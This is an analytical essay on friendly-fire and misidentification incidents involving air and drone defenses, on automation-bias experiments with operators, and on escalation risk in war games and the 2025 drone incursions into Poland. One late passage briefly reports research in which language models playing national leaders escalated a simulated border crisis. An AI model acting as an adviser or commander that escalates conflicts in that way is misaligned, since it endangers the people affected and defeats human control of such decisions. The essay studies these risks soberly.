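On March 1, 2026, the second day of the war, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said the next day that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

Later reports pointed to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says its pilot may have been responding to air activity that possibly included Iranian drones. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) says a fighter is a plausible culprit because everyone survived, which suggests the small missiles that fighters carry rather than the heavy ones that ground batteries fire. This evidence is decent but indirect, and in June Binnie still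 described the report of a single shooter as uncorroborated.

Three masked men who said they were Iranian pilots told Iran's state television that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait that day in two F-5 jets, flying below 50 feet, and that the resulting confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15s. Iran has an obvious motive to claim credit, but the American statement also mentioned Iranian aircraft, so a raid of some kind seems likely. It would have given Kuwaiti pilots good reason to expect hostile jets.

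If one pilot did shoot down all three, the losses were hardly independent mistakes, because each further shot followed from the same belief that the formation was Iranian. The errors in the earlier example of group approval were shared in a similar way.

On December 4, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft." Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Iran had just launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. The pilot is in good condition. It isn't clear whether a weapon hit the jet, and the military is still investigating what the other crew saw and how it chose its target.

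### Airliners

On December 25, 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defenses were firing at Ukrainian drones. Something struck the plane from outside. The pilots at first suspected a bird strike, then diverted across the Caspian Sea with only partial control and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died.

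Russia has not published what its radar operators saw. President Vladimir Putin told his Azerbaijani counterpart that the plane had tried to land several times while Ukrainian drones were attacking Grozny and two other towns, according to Fortune (2024). An airliner circling low over a city under attack is in danger even if the defenders know that an airport is nearby.

Kazakhstan's investigators also noted that the flight had lost its GPS signal, and they urged airlines to assess the risk of flying where this happens, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). Jamming could have made a mistake more likely by making it harder to land, which would keep the plane in the area longer, and by removing the position that the plane broadcasts. But an airliner's ordinary reply to radar does not depend on GPS, so jamming alone would not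 have hidden the plane's identity.

Officials took a long time to acknowledge what caused the crash. The preliminary report described punctures in the fuselage, tail, left engine and wing. In October 2025, Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded perhaps ten meters from the plane, and he blamed technical malfunctions in the air defense system, among other factors. In December, the investigators said that warhead fragments had presumably caused the damage, but that they could not establish what weapon the fragments came from, according to Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau*. In their April 2026 *Joint Statement*, published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Russia and Azerbaijan attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" and announced a settlement on compensation.

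That phrase could mean that the crew mistook the airliner for a drone, that a missile aimed at a drone homed in on the airliner instead, or that the equipment launched or steered wrongly by itself. An explosion ten meters away does not show that a missile malfunctioned, because many air defense missiles are designed to explode near their targets and hit them with fragments. Azerbaijan had also demanded punishment for those responsible but dropped the demand as part of the deal, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. A trial might have established who decided to fire.

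Air defense crews can also misjudge a target when no drones are involved. In January 2020, Iranian forces expecting an American attack shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators said the missile crew had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. The operator also fired without the required approval.

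Closing the airspace protects airliners from the defenders' fire as well as from the drones. At Grozny, an airliner was still trying to land while missiles were in the air.

### An attack drone that got through

Defenders can also mistake a hostile drone for something harmless. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people.

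The first explanation for the deadly drone strike in Jordan was that defenders had mistaken the drone for an American one returning to the base. The Nightly's *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* attributes this account to two officials who spoke to the New York Times. West Hawaii Today's *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan* (2024) carries a more cautious Associated Press account, which said American forces "may have" made that mistake. Both accounts relied on preliminary findings.

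The Army's investigation reached a different conclusion, according to the Washington Post's account in Stars and Stripes (2025). At 5:31 a.m., the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and a powerful camera were following an American drone as it landed. Nobody assessed the object, and the explosion came four minutes later. Soldiers said they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or considered too far away to matter.

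The American drone did play a part, but probably as a distraction, and the attackers may have timed their strike for its landing. The Army withheld more than half of the report's 4,500 pages, so a mistaken identification remains possible. However, the investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft."

The radar detected the object automatically but could not classify drones, so people had to work out what it was. The crew was tired from 12-hour shifts, and the enlisted soldier in charge did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. The base also had no weapon to shoot a drone down, only electronic equipment meant to disable drones or push them off course. Four months earlier, Army Central had turned down requests for a better radar and an air defense system.

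The crew could still have ordered everyone to take cover. If taking cover takes 15 minutes for each of the 350 troops, then at the Copenhagen example's values of €30 an hour and €5 million per life, the order is worth giving when it has more than about a 1 in 5,700 chance of saving three lives. The chance was surely higher than that when an unexplained object flew toward the base 90 minutes after a warning that militias were discussing an attack. The case for the order would be weaker if the radar showed such objects several times a night, because the soldiers would get little sleep and might stop running to the bunkers.

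### What the mistakes have in common

| Case | What the defenders apparently believed | What it was | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso, 2026 | Cartel drone | Reportedly a balloon | CBP personnel |
| Fort Hancock, 2026 | Threatening drone | CBP drone | US military |
| Hessen, 2024 | Hostile drone | American drone | The ship's crew |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles | American fighters | The captain |
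| Kuwait, 2026 | Hostile jets, if the reports are right | Three American fighters | Reportedly one Kuwaiti pilot |
| Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Not public | American fighter | Not public, but the crew of another jet is likely |
| Flight 8243, 2024 | Not public | Airliner | Not public |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Birds or distant objects, if they noticed anything | Attack drone | The watch crew |

Most of these defenders had detected a real aircraft. Better detection would have helped at Tower 22 and probably at El Paso, but the crews at Fort Hancock and on the two warships mainly needed to know whose aircraft they were looking at. Someone on their own side knew. The Super Hornet pilots knew who they were, and the lawyer at headquarters could see their identity on a screen, but the captain did not find out in time.

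A person took part in the decision in most, if not all, of these cases, so requiring human approval is not enough to prevent such mistakes. Approval is an independent check only if the approver has independent information. If a ship's captain and software both rely on the same faulty IFF system, the captain's approval adds little.

Machines would not necessarily have done better. Software using the Gettysburg's data might have made the same mistake faster, and automation contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003. People still make most decisions to fire at aircraft, so the large number of human decisions in the table doesn't show that people are worse at this than machines.

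The table also leaves out the times when a person prevented a mistake. The FBI team at the 2019 Super Bowl stopped in time, and somebody on the Gettysburg may have saved the third jet. A crew that decides a suspicious track is friendly and holds fire usually has nothing to report.

### Why the cases cannot give an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires counts of both mistakes and opportunities to make them, and neither is available. The list of mistakes is incomplete because an error usually becomes public only when somebody dies, a government loses an expensive aircraft or an airport closes. Few people would have heard about the balloon if the FAA had left El Paso's airspace open. On a battlefield, a crew that shoots down one of its own side's cheap drones may never learn of the mistake.

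Errors can be counted as a share of shots fired or as a share of friendly aircraft encountered. By the time of the Gettysburg incident, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. If the Navy had fired once in response to each attempt, the two shots at friendly jets would be about 1 percent of all shots. If friendly aircraft had flown within range of American ships 20,000 times in the same period, a number chosen only for illustration, the Navy would have fired at 1 in 10,000 of them. This second figure is like an alarm's false-alarm rate, while the first relates to its precision.

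The cases are also too few and too different to average. One mistaken belief may account for all three F-15E cases, and the Hessen case would have counted as a shootdown if the ship's missiles had worked. Comparing human approval with automatic fire would be even harder, because it would require counting both the mistakes and the opportunities for mistakes in each mode, under similar conditions.

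## Experiments and studies on people who supervise automated defenses

A person took part in most of the mistaken shots described above. Psychologists distinguish two ways a person can fail as a check on a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It can make an operator fire at a friendly aircraft that the software has labeled hostile, or do nothing about a drone because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. The cry-wolf effect is algorithm aversion that results from many false alarms.

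Base rates encourage operators to approve or dismiss alarms without checking them. In the earlier front-line example, an operator who approves every alarm is right 97 percent of the time, so checking seems like a waste of effort. At the airport, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right 96 percent of the time.

People may supervise reliable machines less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites evidence that people distrust a normally reliable system more after they have seen it fail.

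Attention also lapses when nothing happens. An American general described air defense duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Counter-drone crews in the United States have even less to do. Recorded incursions are so rare at the average installation that many operators will finish a posting without seeing a real intruder.

### Recognizing aircraft with advice from a person or an AI

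Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this subject, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the airplane hidden.

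In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly made the recommendation right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge corrects this.

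The pattern is plausible, but the effects are small. Describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by about three and a half. All the measured factors together explained only about 2 percent of the variation. The drop at the top of the curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

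A bigger problem is that the participants could hardly do the task. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who can't tell the airplanes apart has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, so a changed answer is weak evidence of bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets answered 77 percent of practice rounds correctly, and the civilians 52 percent. The cadets also took into account how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between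 the two.

In 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. The civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimate 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Because of this adjustment, the cadets' greater skill at recognizing airplanes probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

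The researchers also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often (44 and 45 percent), and infer that training reduced over-trust but not under-trust. The similar rates may instead come from how rounds were counted. The analysis was supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it apparently also included rounds in which the two agreed from the start. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and 45 percent of all rounds had AI advice, which gives about 1,580 rounds, close to the reported total of 1,592. If agreement rounds were included, a cadet who was right, heard the AI confirm it and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 44 percent would be weak evidence of distrust.

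### Interfaces and drone swarms

There is less direct evidence on counter-drone operators. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) draw on the COURAGEOUS trials and on work with simulated systems. They write that false alarms tire operators and make them worse at telling real threats from harmless objects, which is the cry-wolf effect. Their lessons come from observing many systems, not from a controlled experiment that varied the number of false alarms. It seems to be unknown how many false alarms it takes before a counter-drone crew stops responding.

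Doroftei and colleagues found that alerts worked best when they showed both how serious a threat was and how certain the system was about it. Grouping repeated alerts for the same track kept operators from being overwhelmed. Operators decided faster when one click turned a camera toward the track and when the latest picture, the track's history and any radio identification appeared together. After an interruption, a small timeline for each track helped them work out what had just happened. Replaying the last 15 to 30 seconds helped them find a track again after something had hidden it.

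Doroftei and colleagues recommend making old tracks fade visibly so that operators don't rely on outdated information. This is directly relevant to the Gettysburg shootdown, in which the ship's friend-or-foe display sometimes showed stale data. They also propose measuring how long operators take to acknowledge an alert and verify a track, which would fill a gap in the airport and COURAGEOUS tests, since those mostly measured sensor performance.

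Experiments with people directing drone swarms are also small. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers instructed a swarm through a language model while researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with stress. Stress was lower while the swarm worked without help and higher when a task failed and the volunteer had to step in. This was not a defense task, and giving new instructions might raise a person's heart rate even without danger. Still, the result fits the general's description, because the person's workload jumps when the automation stops working.

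### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had far more training than any survey participant. On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the crew. The system's friend-or-foe query got no answer. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen.

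US Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's transponder and found that the battery crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Royal Air Force's inquiry also found that the transponder had probably failed but listed seven other contributing factors, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types found worldwide and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The crew could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery also lacked one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft.

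The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little training in recognizing false alarms.

Commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check a target again before the system fired. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the officer directing the battalion's fire then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. Hawley believes that the missile searched for the nonexistent target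 and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died.

The two cases are failures of different kinds of control. In the Tornado case, a crew considered a wrong label and accepted it, while in the F/A-18 case nobody intended to fire at that moment. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

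American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the main phase of the war, and two of them (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a true share of about 2 to 52 percent.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led much of the Army's later work on these failures. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he describes two causes that his team identified in 2004. Designers had automated every function they could and left people to watch for errors, which people do badly, and crews had come to trust the system without question. Hawley blames this largely on the Army, which had become complacent after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War and had reduced its crews' experience and training. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army had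 also expected heavy missile attacks in 2003, which would have required fast, largely autonomous fire.

The Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. It also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This lets commanders order the system readied without also permitting it to fire, which is what they had wanted from standby. But Hawley's proposal to rebuild training around repeated practice on difficult cases made little progress, and routine transfers kept moving soldiers out of their posts before they became experts. He reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

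Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a reason to interpret the shootdowns as confirming his view, and later writers on Patriot rely heavily on him. However, the British inquiry independently criticized the crew's training for teaching them to trust the system, and an Army board criticized "rote drills," so his main conclusion is fairly secure.

Hawley would keep the automatic mode because he thinks a saturation attack with ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who insist on controlling each engagement. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. No more missiles arrived to test that rule, but Hawley considers it impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask for permission.

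### Does the Navy do better?

Aegis, the Gettysburg's combat system, is the usual counterexample. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, find that its settings are very similar to Patriot's. Both systems can leave identification to people, identify tracks automatically while people fire, or fire automatically at tracks that match preset criteria unless someone intervenes. But the services use them differently. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and its 1991 training manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might well be malfunctioning.

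The contrast in policy seems real, but it does not show that Aegis crews make fewer mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship's captain has pointed to a mix-up over track numbers, which would make the system partly responsible. Either way, the crew was fighting a surface battle at the time, and its freedom to overrule the system made the outcome worse.

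The Gettysburg is an even better test, because its crew made the error that critics associate with Patriot. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the friend-or-foe system and the data link were working properly, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The 1991 manual had warned against that assumption. The ship also had much more modern sensors and software than the Vincennes, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, but neither these nor a tradition of human judgment prevented the mistake.

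These cases, like the other mistaken shots, cannot give an error rate, so nobody can say which service does better. Patriot crews also faced ballistic missiles under different conditions.

### How far the experiments apply to trained crews

The cadets are closer to real operators than the civilians are, and they followed wrong advice about half as often, which is encouraging. The Patriot crews were also fully trained, but they had practiced trusting one particular machine, whereas the cadets learn in general terms to think about the limits of AI. Training can therefore reduce automation bias or create it, depending on what it teaches.

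The experiments probably understate the problem in some ways. The AI's advice was wrong in about half the rounds, whereas a crew that sees a good system make hundreds of correct decisions in a row may stop checking it. The cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, and nobody took it at the end of a 12-hour shift. The design also couldn't measure how often people fail to act when no alarm sounds, which is probably the more common danger at a quiet base.

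In other ways the experiments may overstate it. Real crews can question a distant track for longer than ten seconds, and they work with colleagues who may notice a mistake. On the Gettysburg, colleagues did not catch the mistake, and investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have impaired the watch team, according to Task & Purpose. The cadets will also become officers, while enlisted soldiers often supervise the systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend testing sergeants and more experienced officers.

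These studies are decent evidence that people often defer to wrong advice and that preparation changes how often they do. The 8 percent figure is not a sound basis for predicting how many friendly drones a trained crew would shoot down.

### Ten seconds to approve or veto

Ten seconds was enough for the participants to compare three visible features of one airplane, but it is rarely enough to find out whose aircraft a track is. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow 10 to 60 seconds to positively identify a Patriot target and another 20 to select a launcher and send data to the missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and still misidentified it. In ten seconds, a person can do little more than check whether the evidence on the screen is consistent, unless a colleague or another sensor has already gathered independent evidence.

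The rule for unchecked targets then becomes very important. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, and the operator has time to check only half of them but always judges those correctly. The table shows how many would come under fire:

| Rule | Front line (97 hostile, 3 harmless) | Airport (4 hostile, 96 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, and the operator refuses unchecked targets | 48.5 hostile, 0 harmless | 2 hostile, 0 harmless |
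| Approval, and the operator accepts unchecked targets | 97 hostile, 1.5 harmless | 4 hostile, 48 harmless |
| Veto, and the operator stops only targets known to be harmless | 97 hostile, 1.5 harmless | 4 hostile, 48 harmless |

Requiring an operator's approval produces the same results as giving the operator a veto if the operator approves whatever they had no time to check. Requiring approval protects friendly aircraft only if crews may refuse when they are unsure, and a crew trained to engage early will probably not refuse. Hawley similarly says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

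Whether an operator on the front line should refuse unchecked targets depends on what the harmless ones are. Refusing lets about 48 attackers through to save one or two harmless targets. In the earlier formula, the threshold for firing there was about 6 percent, so accepting unchecked targets makes sense if the harmless ones are cheap drones. If they are crewed aircraft, H might be 5,000 instead of 5, which raises the threshold to about 98 percent. The operator should then refuse, because only 97 percent of the alarms are true.

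A ranked list of targets like the one Palmas proposes would help operators use the ten seconds on the most urgent drone, but it can't show whether that drone is friendly.

Setting limits in advance lets people make many of the judgments when they have time to think. A commander could allow automatic fire only in a certain area, during certain hours, and at slow, low-flying objects approaching from the enemy's side. Crewed aircraft could stay out of that area. The British inquiry's criticism of Patriot's missile description supports this approach. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have might have excluded the Tornado before anyone had to decide under pressure.

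But such limits can fail if the assumptions behind them are wrong. If a commander had allowed automatic fire once the Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, the system could have attacked the jets still returning. Crews also need to know which mode the system is in, as the F/A-18 case shows. A veto is still a useful second safeguard if the operator learns something the commander didn't know, such as that an aircraft is late. It works best when the operator watches for a few specific changes like that one, since ten seconds is too short to reconsider every target.

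## Escalation in war games, surveys and border incidents

A mistaken shot does immediate harm, and it can do far more if a government retaliates. Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, is not always deliberate. It can start with an accident such as a misfire, or with a deliberate act that the other side takes more seriously than expected. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists several ways AI might cause escalation, including accidents, miscalculation by machines and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. The studies it reviews deal largely with nuclear forces, but the same mechanisms could operate in a drone defense near a border.

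### How a drone defense could widen a conflict

The most obvious danger is shooting down a rival's crewed aircraft. Most of the mistaken shots described earlier hit the defenders' own side or an ally, and a government that loses an aircraft to an ally will usually accept that it was an accident, but a rival has less reason to. If a mistaken shot kills a crew of two and has a 1 percent chance of starting fighting that kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 102, of which 100 come from escalation. H in the earlier formula for when to fire would have to include those deaths, so defenders near a rival's aircraft should be much surer of their target.

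Defenders can also blame the wrong state. Radar may show where a drone came from, but not who launched it. A Ukrainian drone that strays off course over Russia enters Latvia from the east, as a Russian one would. A false alarm can lead defenders to accuse a state wrongly too.

Near a border, defenders also have a reason to shoot early. An attack drone at 50 meters per second covers 10 kilometers in 200 seconds, so the defenders of a town 10 kilometers from the border gain time by firing before the drone crosses. Their missile then flies over the neighbor's territory and may land there if it misses.

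CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* cites the common fear of "flash wars", in which two automatic systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Two guns that fire only at objects above their own territory can't start one, because neither sends anything toward the other. Interceptor drones could, since they chase their targets and may look like attack drones on radar. Suppose two hostile neighbors launch interceptors automatically at any intruder, and 30 percent of the interceptors stray across the border. If each side launches one per intruder, a single stray drone leads to about 1.4 launches in total and the exchange dies out. If each side launches four, every launch provokes 1.2 more on average, and the exchange grows until somebody stops it or the interceptors run out. No such exchange is publicly known, but the example shows that the firing rule matters more than the speed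 of the software.

Jamming and spoofing can widen a conflict by sending drones into another country, even if no one fires a shot. If a spoofer makes a drone's receiver report a position 50 kilometers east of the true one, the autopilot steers west to compensate, and the drone ends up 50 kilometers west of its route. A jammed drone has to rely on its compass and motion sensors, which drift. If its heading is off by 10 degrees, it will be about 50 kilometers from its route after flying 300 kilometers.

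### Why the loss of a drone may matter less

Destroying a drone kills nobody on board, so its owner may feel less need to retaliate. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this with 28 players who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

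None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed responses such as diplomatic protests, a higher alert level and a show of force. One player summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were the same three that had lost a crew. The game is much weaker evidence of how often a drone loss would lead to strikes. If a third of all teams that lost a drone would recommend strikes, there would still be about a 20 percent chance that none of the four did.

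Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario, also varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

Two shootdowns by Turkey in 2015 fit the same pattern. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone in October but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later. In 2019, the United States answered Iran's destruction of a $130 million Navy drone with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. These cases are weaker evidence than the games because they differed in much besides the type of aircraft.

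The finding suggests that a defense that shoots down only drones is unlikely to start a war, but one that shoots down a crewed aircraft by mistake could provoke the kind of response the other three teams chose. Nobody told the players that the shot was a mistake or that a machine had fired it, so the games don't show whether either fact would have calmed them. The players were also all American and did not face a live opponent who could respond to their plans.

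Restraint after each loss can also make losses more common. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg describes a moral hazard in which leaders use drones more readily and conflicts become more frequent but generally less intense. If shootdowns rose from one to 20 a year as drones replaced crewed aircraft, the total risk of war would double even if each shootdown were a tenth as likely to start one. Lin-Greenberg adds that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones. One team in his war games planned to protect future drone flights with fighter jets, which would have put pilots within range of the same missiles.

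An effective defense can also remove a reason to retaliate. Militias attacked American forces in Iraq, Syria and Jordan more than 150 times between October 2023 and late January 2024, and Washington responded with occasional limited strikes. After a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The timing is decent evidence that intercepting the drone would have prevented at least that escalation. But a government that trusts its defenses may also take more risks.

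### War games with automated weapons

Lin-Greenberg's players responded to the loss of a drone, but no one in the game made decisions at machine speed. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, played a game about machine-speed decisions in which the United States, Japan and China all had large automated forces. The lead author said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage."

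A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the game's moves. During an exercise near disputed islands, Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defenses to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned submarine-hunting aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, also killing people, and the fleets withdrew.

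The automatic defenses therefore did not start the fighting. People apparently made the decision that led to the first deaths, after losing only machines. This is some evidence that losing drones does not always calm a crisis, although the players were also responding to a blockade. RAND nevertheless concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. A single game can show that such an outcome is conceivable, but not how likely it is or whether the same players would have behaved differently with slower weapons.

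According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation risk lowest when people make the decisions and machines are in harm's way, and highest when machines decide and people are exposed. An automatic gun that fires only at drones over an empty field exposes nobody, but the same gun beside a busy air corridor is close to the highest-risk combination because it also endangers people in aircraft.

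*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game that included an accidental shot. Its players, 214 national security experts in 48 teams, advised the president during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for a new AI weapon that could protect the ships. Some teams heard that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and the researchers also varied the crew's training. The president then used the weapon regardless of the teams' recommendations, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

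Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a measurable effect on the rules the teams recommended. That is worrying if it means experts ignore how reliable a weapon is, but the game may have been too small to show an effect. If half the teams heard each version, each group had 24 teams, enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30 percent of teams choosing an option in one group and 70 percent in the other.

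After the misfire, the teams' responses depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate or to keep the status quo. This suggests that an accident's effect depends heavily on how the other side reacts. But every team faced the same misfire, so the game can't show whether a machine's mistake is more dangerous than the same mistake by a person. In 2023, CSIS ran randomized crisis games that varied how much AI each side had, and found no observable difference in the players' strategies.

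An experiment on nuclear threats suggests why a government might advertise that a machine will decide. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a scenario in which Russia threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces in Estonia. Vladimir Putin would make the final decision in one version, and a computer would in the other. An automatic threat may be more believable because its maker can't back down at the last moment. Announcing a zone in which guns fire automatically at any drone could deter intruders for the same reason, but not drones that stray in by accident.

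Researchers have also had language models play the leaders in such games, which tests AI as an adviser or commander, not as a drone defense. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. They argue that a few runs aren't enough to distinguish between the possible reasons such players escalate.

### Russian drones over Poland, Romania and Moldova

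The largest real test came on the night of September 9–10, 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four of them, the first time during the war that NATO aircraft had fired at Russian drones over allied territory. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the defenders had shot down the drones that posed a direct threat, so people were applying a narrower rule than firing at every intruder.

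Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which an ally can request when it feels threatened, instead of invoking the alliance's mutual defense clause. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a mission that brought more fighters and air defenses to its eastern border. Neither side attacked the other. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course. Many European officials doubted this because there were so many drones. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because a deliberate probe by unarmed drones and a navigation failure can leave similar wreckage.

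The night also showed how easily officials can assign blame before they know what caused the damage. A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof, and a Polish diplomat showed a photograph of it at the UN Security Council as evidence of the Russian attack. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita then reported that a missile from a Polish fighter had probably hit the house. Nobody was hurt, and Tusk said that Russia was responsible in any case because it had sent the drones. The mistake did not change NATO's response, but it might have mattered more if people had died.

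Later that month, Tusk said Poland would shoot down objects that clearly violated its airspace but would think twice in less clear situations, such as Russian fighter jets flying near a Polish oil platform. On September 19, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO jets intercepted them without firing. Both cases fit Lin-Greenberg's finding that people treat crewed and unmanned aircraft differently, though two cases can't establish a rule and the fighters were not attacking anything.

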